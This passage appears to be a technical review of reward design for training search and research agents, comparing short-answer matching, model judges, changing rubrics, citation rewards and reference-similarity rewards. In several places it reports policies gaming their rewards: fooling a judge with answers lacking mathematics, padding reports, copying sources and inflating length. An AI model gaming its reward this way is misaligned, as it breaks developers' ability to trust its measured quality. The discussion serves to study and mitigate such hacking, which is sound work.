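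A model that compares answers handles differences in wording better, but it makes mistakes. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare answers, and it agreed with a human annotator on 92.0% of short answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, describes the judge's reward for its search agent as noisy. It used Qwen3-32B as the judge in training because the judge had to score 512 attempts per step, and kept a stronger, independent judge for evaluation.

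A policy can also learn to exploit a judge that compares its answers with known solutions. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the judge accepted answers with no mathematics in them even though it had the known solution. A developer can reduce the risk by showing the judge only the extracted answer, so that confident reasoning and neat headings can't influence the verdict. Limiting the answer's length and rejecting lists of candidates also help.

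### Turning a report into short questions

Take the report on aspirin and first heart attacks again. Suppose its main source is an invented trial in healthy people over 70. Of every 1,000 people, 20 had a heart attack on aspirin and 22 on placebo, while 38 and 28 had serious bleeding. Aspirin prevented the most heart attacks among smokers. A team could write these questions, adding the trial's name to each:

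| Part of the report | Short question | Known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the effect | How many heart attacks did aspirin prevent per 1,000 people? | 2 |
| Risk of bleeding | How many extra people per 1,000 had serious bleeding? | 10 |
| Weighing the two | How many extra people had serious bleeding for each heart attack prevented? | 5 |
| Special groups | In which group did aspirin prevent the most heart attacks per 1,000 people? | smokers |

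The third question is the most useful because the policy has to find four figures and combine them. The original criterion for the last row, naming groups for whom the balance may differ, would not work as a short question because it has many correct answers. Even the first question could have several correct answers if it didn't name the trial, since other trials produced different numbers.

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues followed similar rules when they built their test. For each of 600 Wikipedia articles, a language model wrote five questions that made sense without the article, each with a single answer of fewer than ten words. It also wrote one long query combining them. Generating the set cost \$18.57. The researchers then checked everything by hand and found errors in 77 of the 3,600 queries.

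*TRACE* (2026) reports that a search agent trained mostly on simple lookups soon stops improving, because one or two good searches are enough to answer them. *TRACE*'s developers therefore wrote questions that depend on at least two documents. To check the answers, they gave a separate model call the question and the sources, but not the proposed answer, and had it work the answer out again. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that automatically written questions often have several valid answers or inconsistent solutions, so its developers had an agent with search tools verify each question. Verification matters because an incorrect answer key penalises every correct answer to that question.

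Finally, both *REDSearcher* and *Rufus-Air* discard questions that are too easy or too hard, to avoid groups of tied scores. This left *Rufus-Air* with about 2,200 questions for training.

### Why search agents train this way

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) explains that research agents can learn from short questions with verifiable rewards because short-answer benchmarks supply answers to check against, whereas long reports lack reference answers. The practice continues in *LexiHorizon* (October 2026), which trains a 9-billion-parameter agent for long searches and evaluates it on three sets of short-answer questions.

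Rule-based checks also save judge calls. *DR Tulu* scored 256 reports per training step on up to five changing criteria each, which took up to 1,280 judge calls, not counting those for the permanent criteria. But this saving matters less if searching is the bottleneck. The final *DR Tulu* run took 70 days, and more processors would not have shortened it because the search services limited the number of requests.

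A rule also gives the same score every time, and a judge's average score can be nearly as stable. When GPT-4.1 graded the same answers twice for *DR Tulu*, the average moved from 37.67 to 37.51 on HealthBench and from 66.18 to 66.43 on ResearchQA. Searching was much less repeatable. Two runs of the same agent gave different final answers to 29.3% of 300 short questions, and two identical web searches a short time apart shared only 7.7 of their top ten results on average. Having a known answer removes noise from the grading but not this variation. *REDSearcher* trains in an offline search environment with tens of millions of documents, which should make the results more repeatable.

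The strongest reason to train on short answers that can be checked is that a known answer is harder to exploit than a model judge. In Ackermann and colleagues' school maths experiments, the larger policy learned well from known answers, but it collapsed when it was trained without restraint on rewards from a model judge that had the same answers.

### The same facts asked alone and together

A policy that answers short questions well might still get the same facts wrong in a longer text. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues tested this with 16 open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered five questions on a topic one at a time, then a long query that combined them. The models answered from memory, without search tools.

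All but the two smallest models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately than when they answered them together. Most scored between 30% and 50% in both settings, and a model's two answers to a question were both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time. With 75% agreement, a model that gets 45% right separately and 40% right together would get 30% right in both settings, 15% right only separately and 10% right only together. A third of the facts it gets right when asked separately would therefore be missing or wrong in the longer answer.

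The researchers also report a "signed alignment" score, which was negative for every model, and call this their most critical finding. The score is the sum of the two accuracies minus one, so it is negative whenever they total less than 100%. The negative scores show that the models were often wrong, which is already clear from the accuracies.

Accuracy in the combined answers fell steadily from 51.3% for the first question to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the load of handling several requests at once. Another possible reason is that the question writer began with the best-known facts. Asking each question alone and comparing accuracy across the same five positions would distinguish between these explanations.

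They also found that accuracy was 57% after four correct answers and 24% after three wrong ones, and concluded that errors lead to more errors. The choice of topics could produce the same pattern, because half of the articles were among the most viewed and half among the least viewed. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions right on popular topics and 20% on obscure ones, and no answer influences the next. After four correct answers, the topic is almost certainly popular, so the chance of another correct answer is about 60%. After three wrong answers, the topic is probably obscure, and the chance of a correct answer is 24%.

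Accuracy falls when the questions are combined, whether or not either explanation is right. But this tests training on short answers only indirectly, because nobody trained the models for it and the long query only lists five questions. A search agent may also lose fewer facts, because it can copy figures from the pages it finds.

### Agents trained on short answers, tested on reports

*DR Tulu* makes the stronger claim that reinforcement learning on short answers does not extend to realistic long reports. The team, led by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, gave several existing agents the instructions for four long-form benchmarks and asked for full reports. SQAv2 in the table tests scientific literature reviews.

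| System | Main training | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with one search | no search training | 40.4 | 16.5 | 56.1 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| Search-R1-7B | short answers | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 | 14.9 |
| WebExplorer-8B | short answers | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | short answers | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 | 50.0 |
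| DR Tulu-8B, fine-tuned only | examples of both kinds | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 53.9 |
| DR Tulu-8B, final | the same, then rubrics on reports | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | not public | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 | 64.9 |

The final DR Tulu-8B model leads Tongyi, the best agent trained on short answers, by 15.6 points overall. About ten of those points come from citations, which make up half of the SQAv2 score. The other open agents did not cite sources, so they scored zero on that half. On the content half, DR Tulu-8B averages 95.6 and Tongyi 93.0. If SQAv2 is scored on content alone, the overall lead shrinks to 5.8 points.

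WebExplorer-8B also scored higher than Qwen3-8B on all four benchmarks, including by 17 points on HealthBench. This suggests, but does not establish, that training on short answers transfers partially, because the two models also differ in other ways. Search-R1's very low scores show that transfer can also fail badly.

Some of the shortfall may come from the form of the output. WebThinker, another open agent, wrote answers averaging 92 words on SQAv2 in its default mode. In report mode, a fixed workflow that needs no further training, it wrote about 4,400 words, and its average score over the four benchmarks rose from 28.9 to 50.2.

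The closest thing to a controlled test is a fine-tuning experiment in *DR Tulu*, which trained the same starting model to imitate long-form examples, short-form examples or both. Leaving out the long-form examples substantially lowered scores on every report benchmark. Leaving out the short-form ones reduced accuracy on short questions but hardly affected reports. The paper's reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, so there is no matching run with rewards for short answers.

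Training on reports did not make short answers less accurate. Average accuracy on three short-answer tests rose from 58.0% to 61.3% during reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 checking answers against the known ones. Most of the gain came from WebWalkerQA, where accuracy rose from 31.9% to 39.0%. SimpleQA accuracy changed by only 0.4 points, well within the random variation expected with 1,000 questions.

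### What a match leaves untrained

A policy can answer all four aspirin questions correctly without learning to write a useful report. It gets no reward for selecting the findings a patient needs, putting them in a sensible order, explaining their limits or citing the trial.

Training on short answers may harm structure least, because ordinary language models already write readable text. On DeepResearch Bench, Tongyi scored higher than DR Tulu-8B for readability (45.4 against 42.4) but much lower for depth (34.3 against 44.5) and comprehensiveness (39.1 against 44.2). The gap between the two models was clearest in citation.

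A simple match can even discourage careful qualification. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting that the search found nothing. A developer can subtract 0.5 for a wrong answer and give 0 for an admission, so that guessing has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above one in three. This still doesn't teach the policy to include qualifications, such as that a trial covered only people over 70.

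### Training on reports with changing rubrics

*DR Tulu* went back to using a judge to reward these qualities. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples, most of them searches and answers by GPT-5. It then trained the model with GRPO for 4,000 steps on about 9,000 long-form questions, with judging criteria that changed during training.

For most questions, a language model first writes permanent criteria from documents found by a web search. At each step, the policy writes eight answers. GPT-4.1 reads them with their search results and adds criteria for useful content that the rubric lacks or for faults that the answers share. GPT-4.1-mini scores each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The trainer discards new criteria on which all eight answers score the same, then keeps up to five of the rest with the largest spread in scores. A large spread can mean that a criterion separates good answers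 from bad ones, but it can also come from a judge that scores inconsistently.

The main advantage is that the rubric writer has more information than the policy had for any single answer. Of the criteria written from memory, 22% stated a specific fact the answer should contain, compared with 56% of search-based criteria and 52% of changing criteria. The changing criteria can also deal with unexpected faults. In a small test on one question, some answers contained irrelevant Python code, and the new criteria penalised it until it became less common.

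Training with both changing and permanent criteria raised average performance by up to two points over training with permanent criteria alone. In short runs with fixed rubrics, the best version gained 9.4 points on SQAv2 after 500 steps but changed little on the other three benchmarks (+0.4, −1.7 and −0.1). The full run improved on the fine-tuned model by between 6.4 and 16.0 points on all four.

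Judge models did all of this scoring. ResearchQA uses GPT-4.1-mini, which was also the training judge, while the other three benchmarks use GPT-4.1 or Gemini models. The gains on those three make it less likely that the policy learned only to score well with one judge, but Liu and colleagues' results show that hacking can transfer between judges. A run without fine-tuning earned a higher training reward than the main recipe but scored far lower on the benchmarks, and the developers list hacking of the training judge among the possible causes.

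DR Tulu-8B's results were more mixed on a test that used facts recorded by specialists. GPT-4.1 checked whether each report contained those facts, across 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants. DR Tulu-8B included more of them than Ai2 ScholarQA, an older system built on a Claude model, but fewer than the GPT-5 and Gemini systems.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Between a short match and an overall verdict lies the option of checking each claim in a report. *DR Tulu* includes a reward of this kind for citations. A model splits the report into claims, and a judge gives each claim $c$ two marks. The first, $r(c)$, is 1, 0.5 or 0 according to whether the cited text supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. The second, $p(c)$, is 1 if the cited text is relevant and 0 otherwise. A claim without a citation gets $p(c)=1$, and $r(c)$ is 1 if it needs no citation and 0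 if it does. The claim's score is

$$f(c)=\frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}$$

or zero if both marks are zero. The citation reward is 0.6 times the average of these scores plus 0.4 times the share of citations that point to a text the policy really retrieved.

| Claim in an invented report | $r$ | $p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports it fully | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source supports it partly | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
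| Source is irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs a citation and has none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Needs no citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.53. If all the citations point to retrieved texts, the reward is 0.6 × 0.53 + 0.4 = 0.72. Adding three harmless sentences that need no citation raises it to 0.83, so padding can increase this reward too. A policy can also copy its sources word for word, which the negative rubrics are meant to catch.

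During reinforcement learning, citation precision on SQAv2 rose from 65.3 to 90.5 and recall from 51.6 to 71.6. It is unclear how much of this came from the citation reward. Switching the reward off at step 650 made no difference over the next 650 steps compared with leaving it on, but both branches had already trained with it. The developers left it off to save judge calls, then turned it on again at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped.

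This reward tests whether a source supports a claim, so a false claim can pass if the source is wrong. RLAC's validator compared facts with Wikipedia instead, which is closer to testing whether they are true. Neither method detects an important omission unless someone has listed what the report should contain.

Short questions can supply such a list. A judge would compare the report with the known answers to the four aspirin questions, and the reward would be the share the report got right. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues marked their combined answers this way, and the judge agreed with a human annotator on 94.8% of them, slightly more than on the short answers. Long answers are therefore not necessarily harder to mark when the judge only has to find specific facts, though a real report would be much longer than these combined answers.

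### Rewarding similarity to a reference text

If good reference answers exist, the reward can measure how closely the policy's text resembles them. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared four rewards in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, and BERTScore compares the meanings of their words numerically. PrefBERT, the researchers' own model, has only 150 million parameters and learned from 19,000 rated answers to predict how good an answer is compared with its reference. The fourth, GRM-Llama-3B, is a reward model that uses no reference.

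They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each reward on explanations, general instructions and writing tasks. GPT-4 then rated the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers also rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names.

| Reward | GPT-4 rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
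| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| GRM-Llama-3B, no reference | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the last two policies as equally good, but the human raters placed the one trained without a reference far below the original model. That policy's answers had reached the length limit by step 60. *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, an earlier draft of the same work by Liang, Li and colleagues, adds that the policy broke every word limit they examined and that some of its answers were cut off. Without the human ratings, the only reason to prefer PrefBERT would have been its size.

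PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets (3.55, 3.6 and 3.5). An average can't be lower than all of its components, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Either way, the gain over the original model is modest.

Comparing answers with a reference seems to discourage ever-longer answers, but the method still relies on good answers resembling the reference. That is reasonable for a short explanation or a summary but less so for a research report, and PrefBERT's tests used references averaging only 185 words.

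### Mixing the signals

A team can use different training signals for different prompts. *An Open and Reproducible Deep Research Agent for Long-Form Question Answering* (2025) trains on preferred and rejected answers to both factual questions and open research questions. When two answers have the same preference score, it favours the one with more searches, which could teach the agent to search more than it needs to. *DR Tulu* mixes both kinds of question only during fine-tuning.

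GRPO compares an answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so one batch can include prompts scored 0 or 1 for a match and prompts scored by a rubric, without a common scale. But if the algorithm averages over all tokens in the batch, as *DR Tulu*'s does, a 3,000-token report has ten times the influence of a 300-token answer with the same advantage. The original form of GRPO avoids this by averaging within each answer first.

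A team can also use both signals on one report. Suppose a polished report gets a rubric score of 0.9 but states none of four known facts correctly. Averaging the rubric score with the share of correct facts gives 0.45, while multiplying them gives 0. Multiplication prevents good style from making up for wrong facts, but if most reports score zero, the policy has little to learn from. The team could start with the average and switch to multiplication once most reports get some of the facts right.

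### Choosing a signal

The following order starts with the signals that are hardest to exploit and adds a judge only for what they can't measure.

1. List what a good answer must get right, and mark every item that has a single known answer. If those items cover what users need, train on short answers, check them by rule where possible, and use no quality judge.
2. If users need full reports, first fine-tune the model on good reports and train its searching on short questions. Then have qualified readers compare its reports blind. Better instructions or a fixed report workflow may fix some faults without more training.
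3. If claims lack support, add a claim-by-claim reward and watch for padding and copying. If the task has good reference texts that answers should resemble, try a trained similarity model and track length.
4. If the main faults are in selection, depth or qualification, use a rubric judge. Audit it beforehand, set a stopping rule, and keep short questions in the training mix.
5. Hold back a separate set of short questions and repeat the blind reading during training. If accuracy falls, or readers prefer an earlier checkpoint while the judge's score rises, go back to that checkpoint.
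6. If the team has neither known answers nor qualified readers, do not train against a judge, because nothing independent of a model can show whether the answers are improving.
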